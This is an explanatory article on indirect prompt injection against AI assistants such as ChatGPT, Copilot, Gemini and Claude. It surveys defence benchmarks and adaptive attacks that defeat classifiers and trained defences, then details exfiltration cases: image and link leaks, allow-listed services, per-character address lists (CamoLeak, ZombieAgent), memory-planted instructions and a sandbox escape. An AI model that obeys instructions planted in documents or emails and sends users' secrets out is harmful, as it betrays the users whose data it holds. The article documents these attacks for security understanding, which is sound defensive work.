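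Thirteen pages written from scratch around new pretexts failed in all 130 trials. Some of the same pretexts worked up to 60 per cent of the time when the researchers put them into a page that had already succeeded. An attacker who has one working page therefore has most of what they need to make others.

The percentages are of little use for judging current products, because OpenAI released gpt-4o in May 2024, the other models were small, and the agent took only one step. When Rahman and Kim tried their pages on ChatGPT itself, it leaked the secret in none of 48 valid trials, but they checked only its replies and connected no company data. They could not tell what had stopped the leak. The lasting finding is that a perfect score against openly worded attacks was almost no guide to the results against reworded ones.

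### Training, marking and filtering

The most direct remedy is to train the model to rank instructions by source, as Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. One common method is to generate documents that contain planted commands and train the model to carry on with the user's task. This works on the attacks it covers. When Rahman and Kim tested SecAlign, a published method of this sort, on a small Llama model, the model went from obeying a standard planted command 20 times out of 20 to never obeying it. But the trained model leaked the secret in 32.5 per cent of trials with the reworded attacks, no better than the untrained one.

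OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol is a much newer example. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured 99.99 per cent robustness against direct injection but 97.13 per cent against indirect injection, the kind connected assistants face.

Changing the model's input takes less work than changing the model. Spotlighting puts special marks in the text to show the model which parts to trust. Microsoft uses it to isolate untrusted input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. These techniques can cut the success rate of a benchmark's stock attacks to about 1 per cent.

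Better-worded standing instructions can also help, though unreliably. When Rahman and Kim forbade the agent to sign, encode, log or transmit the secret "in any form", gpt-4o stopped leaking it. When they removed those three words but kept the list of forbidden acts, the leak rate rose to 49 per cent.

Vendors can also put a classifier in front of the model, as Microsoft does with its Prompt Shields. A classifier has an advantage over the assistant because it only has to detect attacks, not complete a task as well. Rahman and Kim built one that flagged all 80 of their reworded attacks and raised no false alarms on clean pages. They treat this result as an upper limit because they had told the classifier exactly what to look for. EchoLeak's discoverers got past Microsoft's classifier with an email that read like a note to a colleague.

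### When the attacker knows the defence

Most of these success rates come from static tests, in which researchers run a fixed collection of known attacks. A real attacker can study a defence and change the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against attacks adapted in this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had no obvious reason to make the field's defences look bad.

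"The Attacker Moves Second" reports attacks on twelve published defences, some against planted instructions and some against users trying to get harmful answers. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a wording, tried it, scored the result and used the score to propose a better one. Attack success rates against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from as low as 1 per cent to above 95 per cent. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the rate rose from 2 per cent to 96 per cent. Three classifiers, including Google's commercial Model Armor, let through more than 90 per cent of attacks, and a fourth let through 71 per cent.

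Some successful attacks were worded like ordinary office rules, for example by claiming that company policy required an extra step before the task could go ahead. A classifier strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

MELON, a more ingenious defence, runs the model twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model takes the same action both times, the retrieved text must have prompted it, and MELON flags an attack. The attack program still succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any information about how MELON worked. Given that information, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time, by finding text that did not trigger the malicious action in the second run.

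The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The programs had plenty of computing power and, against the classifiers, got feedback on how suspicious each attempt had looked. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how hard that would be for someone with one email and no feedback. They also think classifiers are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks. But their results mean that a low score on a static test is poor evidence of safety, even when it is reported honestly.

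A more recent case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of the product's automatic safety mode, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no successful attacks. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Claude Code that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of tries.

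### How often attacks succeed now

Vendors publish some of these figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, includes a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built from public contests. It contains 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models, arranged in 37 scenarios, including data theft. An attacker had a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 with one attempt, 0.7 per cent with ten and 1.0 per cent with fifteen. With fifteen attempts, the chance was 9.2 per cent against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most of the others.

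The same card reports a harsher test, in which Gray Swan trained an attacking program on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against the newer models. Against Fable 5.1, the program succeeded in 9.3 per cent of attempts, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's injection detectors on, those figures fell to 2.05 per cent and 18 scenarios. Claude Opus 5 did better, at 0.39 per cent and 11 scenarios with the detectors on, although Fable 5.1 had beaten it on the contest benchmark.

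The most relevant test for office work is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, which plants attacks in long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded 2.4 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 per cent against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 per cent against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4 per cent against Grok 4.5. The results are labelled k = 5, which normally means five attempts. PromptArmor advertises the benchmark as unusually hard for leading models, so these success rates are probably towards the high end.

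People who expect the problem to keep shrinking have considerable evidence. In late 2025, ten attempts with strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 33.6 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Less than a year later, ten attempts with a different set of Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.7 per cent of the time. Successive models have also improved on the same test. On FrontierBreach, OpenAI's figure fell from 33.3 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4 per cent with Grok 4.5 to 33.3 per cent with Grok 4.7. In 129 scenarios for agents that use a web browser, no attack succeeded against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* says this may mean the problem is solved for such agents.

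All of these models take in instructions and documents as one stream of tokens, so that design alone can't explain a spread from 2.4 to 91.4 per cent. Much of the difference must come from how well each company trains its models. Training may also be able to go further. In image recognition, Nasr and colleagues point out, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, but training against attacks that kept adapting to the model made it robust, at least to the kind of attack used. The work on role confusion doesn't prove that a model can't learn to follow its markers. And an assistant doesn't have to be perfect for an attacker to give up.

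That case shows that something has changed since 2023, but it is weaker evidence of where the trend ends, partly because the tests keep changing. Opus 5 first scored 2.0 per cent on Gray Swan's benchmark with fifteen attempts. By September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks had been added to the reported results, it scored 4.8 per cent, most likely because the newer attacks were better. Anthropic notes that its browser attacks, first created against Opus 4.7, still succeed against more recent models without the additional safeguards, so the model's training can't fully explain the browser result.

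Coding figures have moved similarly. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 withstood every attack in one coding test in February 2026, and later that by May an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7 per cent of attempts. A stronger attacker seems a more likely explanation than a weaker model. Some models do get worse, though. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking planted instructions.

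### What a small failure rate adds up to

Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one makes no difference to the next. One attempt fails with chance 1 − *p*, and all *n* attempts fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*n*. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with chance

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. The attacker reaches even odds after 69 attempts. If the vendor cuts *p* to 0.1 per cent, even odds take 693 attempts, about ten times as many. That increase matters a lot if each attempt is expensive or risky, but very little if a program can make them overnight.

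Published tests make it possible to check the formula, because some give both the success rate for one attempt and the rate after many.

| Target and test | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
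| Claude Fable 5.1, coding, detectors on | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, detectors on | 0.39% | 200 | 54% | 28% | Anthropic |
| gpt-4o, rewordings of one attack | 52% | 3 | 89% | 96% | Rahman and Kim |

In every Claude test, the measured figure is below the formula's, and the gap is wide when there are many attempts, because *p* is an average over very different situations. Imagine that half of all assistants fall for an attack 2 per cent of the time and the other half never do. The average is 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts the attacker has broken only about 43 per cent of the assistants, because repetition doesn't work on the second half. If an attack has failed fifty times against an assistant, that assistant is probably one it can't break. But an assistant in the vulnerable half has an 87 per cent chance of a breach after 100 attempts, which is higher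 than the average suggests, and a company may not know which half its assistant is in.

For the gpt-4o row, by contrast, the formula underestimates the success of an attacker who tries a different wording each time. The row's figures come from only five wordings, which ranged from useless to almost certain to work, so such an attacker soon finds an effective one. The formula also underestimates attackers who learn from their failures, because *p* rises as they learn.

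Successful attacks are also correlated. Thousands of companies use the same model, so a wording that works on one company's assistant has a good chance of working on the next. Anthropic's card illustrates this with one email sent to a thousand inboxes.

Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests overstate an attacker's chances, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every repeated attempt. That is true of someone who sends a hundred strange emails to the same finance department. But anyone can buy many of these assistants, so an attacker can practise on their own account, where the victim sees none of the failures. The practice account won't match the victim's mailbox exactly, but the model and its filters may be much the same. In that case, most of the *n* attempts in the formula are practice runs, and the victim may receive only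 one email.

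## How the data gets out

A model produces only text, so even when it follows a planted instruction, it can't send data anywhere by itself. Other software has to act on that text and contact a server the attacker can read. Depending on the product, that software is the user's browser, a program on the vendor's servers, or a program on the machine where the assistant runs code.

| Exit | What the model writes | What makes the outward request | Usual safeguard |
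|---|---|---|---|
| Image or link | An address inside its answer | The user's browser | Removing outside addresses, or limiting where images may come from |
| Trusted service | An address on a permitted site | The browser, or the machine running the assistant's code | The allow-list itself |
| Browsing tool | A request to open a page | The vendor's server | Checks on the address and on planted instructions |
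| Code execution | A program | The machine that runs it | Cutting that machine off from the internet |

Trusted services are a way to bypass the safeguard on another exit route, but researchers have used them so often that they should be discussed separately.

### Images and links

In August 2024, getting data out often still required the user to click a link. Slack AI answers questions using a company's Slack messages, and PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how one user of a workspace could steal data from another. The attacker posted a single message in a new public channel. Slack AI's searches included public channels the user had never joined, so when a developer asked for a key they had stored in a private channel, the search retrieved both messages. The model followed the instructions in the attacker's message and showed the developer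 a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would send the key to the attacker. The answer cited only the developer's own message.

Slack at first called the evidence insufficient and replied that public channels are meant to be searchable by anyone in the workspace. That was correct, but the data leaked through the link. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published its findings, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

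The attacker in the Slack case needed an account in the victim's workspace, but a complete outsider can carry out most of the later attacks, and the main ones don't require anyone to click a link. Assistants have also gained tools for browsing and running code, which give attackers more ways to get data out. Vendors have become more willing to treat reports of such attacks as security flaws, though Anthropic still rejected one in October 2025.

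Images can leak data without a click, as in EchoLeak. Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, reported this leak to both Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat that May by restricting which images the page could load, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. OpenAI added a first check on addresses in December, but left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps. In June 2024, GitHub limited the images its coding assistant could show. Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat* lists five earlier products with the same leak: ChatGPT, Google Bard, Writer, Amazon Q and Google's NotebookLM.

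A year later, Noma, the firm that discovered ForcedLeak, found the same kind of flaw in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching a company's mail, calendars and documents, and called the attack GeminiJack. According to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, the attacker planted instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. When an employee's search brought up that text, Gemini answered the employee but also ran a search the attacker had chosen, for example for emails from the sales department. It put the results into the address of an image, which the employee's browser requested from the attacker's server.

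Sasi Levi, who leads Noma's research, told TechNadu that Google had no safeguard to filter HTML, the code web pages are written in, out of the assistant's output. Noma extracted long emails this way and did not look for an upper limit.

Google already knew that data could leak through external images. On 13 June 2025, its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* stated that the Gemini app and Gemini in Google Workspace did not display external images, so EchoLeak's zero-click method did not apply to them. Noma reported the flaw in Gemini Enterprise at about the same time, in June according to SC Media and in May according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. Google had therefore blocked this route in some Gemini products but not in another. Rehberger worries about the same problem at OpenAI, where a developer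 may not know that a safeguard exists.

Google confirmed to SecurityWeek that Noma's description was accurate, and had fixed the problem by November. It also separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, a related product with the same weakness, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*.

### Trusted services that work for anyone

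An allow-list doesn't control who reads the data once it reaches a permitted site. Many large sites store or forward data for anyone who opens an account, including an attacker.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes an attack of this kind on ChatGPT's connectors. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) dates the attack to 6 August 2025. The victim uploads a document containing invisible text and asks for a summary. This text makes ChatGPT search the victim's Google Drive for API keys (passwords that programs use) and put them into the address of an image.

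Before showing an image, ChatGPT's page sent the image's address to an OpenAI service that checked whether it was safe. The service rejected the researchers' server, so they moved the image to Azure Blob Storage, where anyone can rent space from Microsoft, and the check accepted it. Azure lets customers log every request for their files, including any extra text in the address. The image was genuine and harmless, but the request for it put the stolen keys in the researchers' log.

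Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes an attack that got past a much better safeguard. The target was Copilot Chat on GitHub, which answers questions about code using any repositories the user can open. A researcher hid instructions in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) using an official GitHub feature for invisible comments. When another user asked Copilot Chat about the pull request, the model followed the hidden instructions, using that user's access to private code.

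GitHub's page loaded images only from GitHub's own domains. To show images from elsewhere, GitHub used a relay called Camo, which fetched them and passed them on. Camo accepted only addresses that GitHub had already signed with a secret key. An attacker could get an address signed, but adding a stolen password to it afterward would invalidate the signature.

The researcher got around this by preparing a separate signed address for every letter and symbol, each leading to an invisible one-pixel picture on the researcher's server. The planted text contained instructions for Copilot to spell out the secret using these pictures. The victim's browser requested the pictures through Camo, and the attacker could read the secret from the order of the requests. In the demonstration, the researcher stole a description of an undisclosed security flaw from a private project. Legit Security scored the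 vulnerability at 9.6 out of 10. By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed it by disabling all images in Copilot Chat.

This works because the model's choice of address carries information. If it can pick any of *N* permitted addresses, each request can reveal up to log₂ *N* bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, that is about 5.2 bits, or one character, so a 20-character key takes 20 requests. With 36² = 1,296 addresses, one for each pair of characters, the same key takes 10. Rehberger described a basic version in 2023. According to Embrace The Red, it is still possible in principle against OpenAI's newer link check, and OpenAI acknowledges this.

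The third case involved Anthropic's own service. Claude Cowork is an assistant for everyday office work that can read folders on the user's computer and run code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept apart from the real one. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the virtual machine could contact only a short list of sites, partly to stop this kind of theft. That list included Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude.

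Two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a preview in January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated an attack on it. Instructions hidden in a document made Claude upload the user's largest file to Anthropic with the attacker's access key, which put the file in the attacker's Anthropic account. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for the main demonstration. In a second scenario, Opus 4.5 also sent out customer records, although it resisted injections better.

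Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* recounts that Rehberger had already reported the same exfiltration route in Claude's chat product. Anthropic closed the report, then said on 30 October 2025 that it should not have done so. The flaw was still unfixed when Cowork came out. Anthropic then began updating Cowork's virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

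### Requests from the vendor's own servers

When an assistant opens a web page for a user, the request often comes from the vendor's servers. If the vendor is Google, the company's network monitoring records routine traffic between an employee's browser and Google, but not the connection from Google's server to the attacker's.

*The Trifecta* (2025), by the security firm Tenable, describes how data could leave Gemini through its browsing tool, which fetched pages for it to summarise. Google had already stopped Gemini from displaying outside images and had redirected links to a Google address, but those safeguards applied only to what appeared on the screen. Tenable got the browsing tool to fetch a page whose address contained the user's saved information and location, without anything suspicious having to appear in Gemini's answer.

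Gemini rejected Tenable's first attempt as odd. But an optional display of Gemini's reasoning showed the internal format it used to call the browsing tool, and a request in that format worked. This resembles Ye and colleagues' finding that text in the right style can gain authority it shouldn't have. Tenable also filmed a complete attack, in which a malicious website added instructions to the victim's search history and Gemini later read them.

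According to the timeline in Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool*, Google first classified the report as an "abuse risk" and fixed the flaw on 18 June 2025, two months after receiving the report. The stolen data was modest compared with a mailbox, but the exit does not restrict what data can leave through it. CoSnitch later took emails through an exit of this kind, and Radware's *ZombieAgent* reports getting data out of ChatGPT through OpenAI's servers as well as through images.

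A chat service can also make the request. Slack and Discord fetch any address posted in a chat to show a title and a preview picture. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, points out that an assistant that posts in such a chat could leak data by writing a link, even if nobody clicks it. Slack lets app developers switch off previews for their app's messages, but they have to know to do it.

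Users have little chance of noticing any of this. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built a test agent that automatically previewed web pages, gave it secrets, and asked it to summarise a page whose description contained hidden instructions. The agent sent data out in about 89 per cent of 480 runs. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, a safety check on the agent's answer found nothing wrong. Splitting the secret across several requests cut the amount leaked in any single request by 73 per cent, enough to get past simple filters that look for sensitive data leaving a network. The agent used a small open model with almost no standing instructions, so the 89 per cent figure is not a guide to commercial products. The safety-check result is more likely to carry over, because an agent can produce a good summary and still leak data while preparing it.

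### Running code, and answering back

Many assistants can write and run short programs to do calculations or build spreadsheets. A program can also open a network connection, so vendors run these programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that usually has little or no internet access.

ChatMate, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot from the security company Rubrik, broke out of Copilot's sandbox. An employee uploads a Word document with hidden text, and Copilot runs the attacker's code. According to the summary in *Phantom Keystrokes* (Fiehler, 2026), the code got past Copilot's safety checks, gained full control inside the sandbox, and used a flaw in the surrounding cloud system to reach the underlying server. Unlike the sandbox, that server had internet access.

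ChatMate gave the attacker a two-way channel into the victim's live Copilot session. With the routes described so far, an attacker mostly has to decide in advance what to ask for. With ChatMate, the attacker could type a request, read the full answer, and then decide what to ask next. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) calls this "remote prompt execution" and presents ChatMate as its first public example, while acknowledging that Reprompt had a closely related loop. Reprompt relied on Copilot's ordinary web access, whereas ChatMate had to create its own connection.

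Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2026-32193, with a severity of 8.8, and fixed it before Rubrik published. Fiehler calls the attack relatively easy, which is hard to reconcile with a chain that needed several break-ins, including an escape from a Microsoft sandbox.

In June 2026, PromptArmor reported a way around the network restrictions in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for longer office tasks. Planted commands could leak Outlook emails and SharePoint files, and pressing the stop button didn't prevent this. Microsoft had mitigated the flaw by 19 August.

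### New features keep adding exits

Microsoft was the first vendor to fix the image leak, in 2023. In September or October 2025, Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could now display a small web page inside the chat. Microsoft had removed ordinary image tags from these pages, but a page can load outside material in other ways, such as a background picture or a font. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes how Rehberger used Copilot to look for gaps and found that the page's rules were looser for fonts than for images, so a font request could carry an email to an outside server.

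The user normally had to open the preview, but an attacker could plant instructions for Copilot to open it. The attack worked in Word and Excel, and the rules on outside content varied with the program Copilot was running in. Rehberger reported the leak on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026.

Late in 2025, Microsoft also gave the Copilot in its Edge browser a tool for opening web addresses. Rehberger planted text that made Copilot open an address containing everything it had saved about the user. Google's code editor, Antigravity, includes an agent that can control a browser. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which instructions in a blog post caused passwords and source code to leak through this agent.

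Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each closed the known routes for leaking data, then added a feature that contacts the outside world in a way the old safeguards don't cover. This pattern partly reflects where researchers look. Rehberger inspects Copilot's list of tools for new entries, and a security firm gets more attention for breaking a product released two days ago than an old one. Researchers also rarely publish the features they examined without finding a leak, so nobody knows what share of new features creates a new route.

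### Are these just ordinary web bugs?

Web developers would recognise nearly everything in these attacks, since unfiltered HTML, loose allow-lists, overlooked font rules and sandbox escapes are older than AI assistants. Reddy and Gujral match each step of EchoLeak to standard lists of security weaknesses. They class the Teams step as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to make a request. One could conclude that the AI merely triggers bugs the vendors should have fixed anyway.

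The repairs lend this view some support. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, limiting which sites the agent could contact worked considerably better than changing its prompt. Google Colab, a service for writing and running code in notebooks, is an even better example. Rehberger reported that Colab's assistant could leak data through images, though it could not yet read the user's notebook, so there was little to steal. Google fixed the leak before it let the assistant read notebooks. Embrace The Red describes how text planted in a notebook could then make the assistant talk like a pirate, but could not make it leak data through images. The assistant still followed planted instructions, but an ordinary fix had removed the easiest way to exploit that.

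But Colab also shows that "ordinary bug" is an incomplete description. The image leak hardly mattered until the model could read something private, though the display code had not changed. In other cases it is hard to find a bug outside the model at all. Azure is supposed to log requests for its customers' files, and Anthropic's API is supposed to accept uploads from anyone with a valid key. Camo's signatures did prevent attackers from writing a secret into an address, but Camo had no defence against software inside the victim's own session that could read the secret and use it to choose among addresses. This was because, before Copilot Chat, an attacker would have had to run code on the victim's page to do that, and GitHub had separate protections against it.

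Lan and colleagues identify another difference from ordinary request forgery, in which the attacker has to know which service to call and how to format the request. When a language model makes the request, the attacker can describe the aim in plain English and let the model work out the details, so the same text may work on several products with different tools.

The objection is right about many of these exits individually. A careful team could have filtered Gemini Enterprise's HTML, kept rented storage off OpenAI's list of safe addresses, and checked whose key Cowork was using. Those failures point to immature engineering. Immature engineering explains CamoLeak less well, and there remains a problem that careful engineering can reduce but probably not eliminate. Whenever a model has read a secret and then chooses what to send or where to send it, that choice can reveal part of the secret.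 GitHub avoided this by turning off images in Copilot Chat, which took little away from users. Turning off web search and code execution would close the exits they create just as effectively, but those features are among the main reasons people use an assistant.

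## What the patches changed, and how the flaw came back

When an assistant leaks data, the vendor usually patches the feature responsible rather than removing it. OpenAI has done this several times with ChatGPT, as has Microsoft with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Published research on both products shows what each patch fixed, what it left open, and what the next attack used.

### ChatGPT's browsing tool

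In February 2025, OpenAI added Deep Research to ChatGPT, a mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources and then writes a report. Users could connect it to Gmail, so one task could involve both reading private mail and opening web pages. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that exploited this combination. Radware's researchers sent an email with hidden text telling the agent to find an employee's name and address in the mailbox, then open a URL containing them. The victim only had to ask for a report on the day's mail.

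OpenAI was already checking the addresses of images before ChatGPT displayed them, but Radware found no comparable check on pages the agent opened itself, so the data could go to any server. The agent did refuse a plain instruction to send the data to an outside site, and it refused again when the email claimed the user had asked for this. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools, learned that one could open a web address directly, and named that tool in the email. This worked some of the time, and more often once they added an instruction to keep trying, with the excuse that the connection was unreliable. But the agent sometimes opened the address without the personal data in it.

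The final version told the agent to convert the data to Base64 first, supposedly to keep it secure. Base64 rewrites data in letters, digits and a few symbols, and anyone can reverse it because it uses no key. According to Radware, the model treated the encoding as a security measure, and the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string. This version succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many there were.

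Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. The fix let ChatGPT open a web address only exactly as it had received it. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), the model could no longer join words into a new address, add parameters to an existing one, or insert the user's data. Any attack that writes a secret into an address has to do one of these things, so the fix covered far more than Radware's email.

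On 26 September, Radware reported a way around it, named ZombieAgent. This time the attacker's email listed complete addresses on the attacker's server, identical except for the last character, with one for each letter, one for each digit, and one for a space. The planted text told ChatGPT to find the secret, put it in lower case, and open the addresses that spelled it out. ChatGPT opened them unaltered, as the rule required, and the attacker could read the secret in the server's log.

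The characters also had to stay in order, so Radware made a separate address for each character at each position. A block of *b* characters needs 26*b* addresses for letters and 10*b* for digits. A block of ten therefore needs 360 addresses, or 370 if the text can include spaces, and a short program can generate them.

OpenAI took longer to fix this flaw. Radware reported it through Bugcrowd, which runs reward schemes for people who find flaws. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and passed the report to OpenAI by 30 September. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* confirms the September report and the December fix, and dates Radware's publication to 8 January 2026.

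Johann Rehberger had described a basic version of the method in 2023, and CamoLeak had used one-pixel images in the same way against GitHub. So when OpenAI wrote its rule, a published technique could already get around it. OpenAI may have known this and decided that a partial fix was better than none.

### What a choice among fixed addresses can carry

The arithmetic is the same as for CamoLeak's pictures. Each choice among 37 addresses carries log₂ 37 bits, or about 5.2, which is enough for one character. With *n* requests, an attacker can distinguish 37^*n* messages, or about 4.8 quadrillion with ten requests.

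The private data is leaked through which addresses ChatGPT opens and in what order, so a filter that examines each address separately will find nothing wrong. All 37 addresses were in the email, ChatGPT has not changed them, and none of them contains private data.

Shortening the list of addresses doesn't close the channel. With two addresses, each request can still carry one bit, so an attacker can extract any data given enough requests. Even a single address can reveal whether a mailbox mentions a merger, if the planted text instructs the assistant to open the address only in that case. To close the channel completely, a vendor would have to prevent private data from influencing which requests the assistant makes or whether it makes them. Testing individual addresses can't establish this, because the same address might be harmless in one conversation and used to leak data in another.

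OpenAI's rule still made stealing data slower. ShadowLeak could send a name and a street address in one request, whereas ZombieAgent needed one request per character. A 2,000-character email would therefore take 2,000 requests, which a vendor could notice or cap. But a cap protects long documents much better than short secrets, since a six-digit login code takes only six requests.

After ZombieAgent, OpenAI's next restriction stopped the agent from opening links found in emails unless they appear in a well-known public index, according to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. An address that an attacker has just made up for one email would normally not be in such an index.

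This rule is better than the previous one because it makes the attacker's list hard to supply. An attacker would now need a set of distinguishable pages that are already in the index, on a site whose visits they can monitor, and setting this up takes preparation and leaves traces. Anyone who managed it could still use the pages to leak data as before. Also, as Particle.news describes it, the restriction applies to emails, but Radware points out that planted text could arrive through any connector, including shared files and tickets.

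### Rules that worked separately and failed together

ZombieAgent also got past two rules that OpenAI had made to stop attackers from storing instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The first rule kept ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat once it had used a connector there, so a planted email could not write to memory directly. The second rule kept ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses if they were stored in memory.

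But the first rule worked in only one direction, so ChatGPT could still read its memory and then use a connector. It could also change its memory by following instructions in a file the user had shared. The researchers therefore used a shared file to plant two notes in its memory. One was an instruction to read an email with a certain subject line whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The other was an instruction to save anything sensitive the user mentioned. The notes did not break the second rule because the addresses were in the email rather than in the notes.

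After the user had shared the file once, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's instructions before answering each later message, even in a new chat. In another demonstration, the email made ChatGPT send addresses from the victim's inbox to the attacker's server, which then mailed the same instructions to each address.

OpenAI had written sensible rules for the memory and for the connectors, but the attack used a path between them that neither set of rules covered. Such gaps become harder to find as a product gains features, because each new feature can combine with every existing one.

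Stored instructions also complicate repair, because a vendor can block the route an attacker used to write to an assistant's memory without removing what the attacker wrote. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* still advises users to check Copilot's memory from time to time and delete suspicious instructions, although Microsoft has fixed that flaw.

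### Copilot and the Bing entry

EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot through Teams, a service on the page's allow-list. The allow-list that Ravia published in June 2025 also included bing.com and every address under it. A year later, Varonis published an attack that used Bing in much the same way.

*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack on Copilot's enterprise search page. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site, and Copilot carried out a request contained in the link. Varonis had used the same kind of link in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot. Taler writes that the team was surprised that the technique worked in the enterprise product, which supposedly had more safeguards.

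The planted request was for Copilot to search the victim's mail, take the subject line of an email, and put it into the address of an image. The subject line may be all an attacker needs, because many services put login codes there.

Microsoft had a filter that wrapped Copilot's answer in a block that browsers display as plain text, so an image tag inside it would do nothing. But Copilot shows its answer while the model is still writing it, and the filter ran only once the answer was complete. The browser therefore requested the image, sending the data with the request, before the filter made the tag harmless. This is a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

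The browser still loaded images only from sites on the allow-list. Bing, which was on the list, has a feature that finds pictures similar to one the user supplies. To do that, its servers fetch the picture from whatever address the request contains. So the browser contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server with the email's title in the address.

Microsoft published its entry for the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on 4 June 2026. It rated the flaw critical but scored it 6.5, which is medium on the scale it used. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*. Microsoft also judged that the harm stayed within the flawed component's security boundary. It had judged the opposite for EchoLeak, although both attacks sent data out through a second Microsoft service.

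Taler argues that the attack needed all three weaknesses: the link, the late filter and Bing. If so, Microsoft could have stopped it by repairing any one of them, but it did not say in its entry which it repaired. Taler advised security teams to treat any allow-listed site that fetches web addresses on request as a possible route for stolen data.

### ReLeak

In September 2025, Cato Networks bought Aim Security, whose researchers had discovered EchoLeak. The same team, now called Cato AI Labs, went back to Copilot the following summer. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reports three new zero-click attacks.

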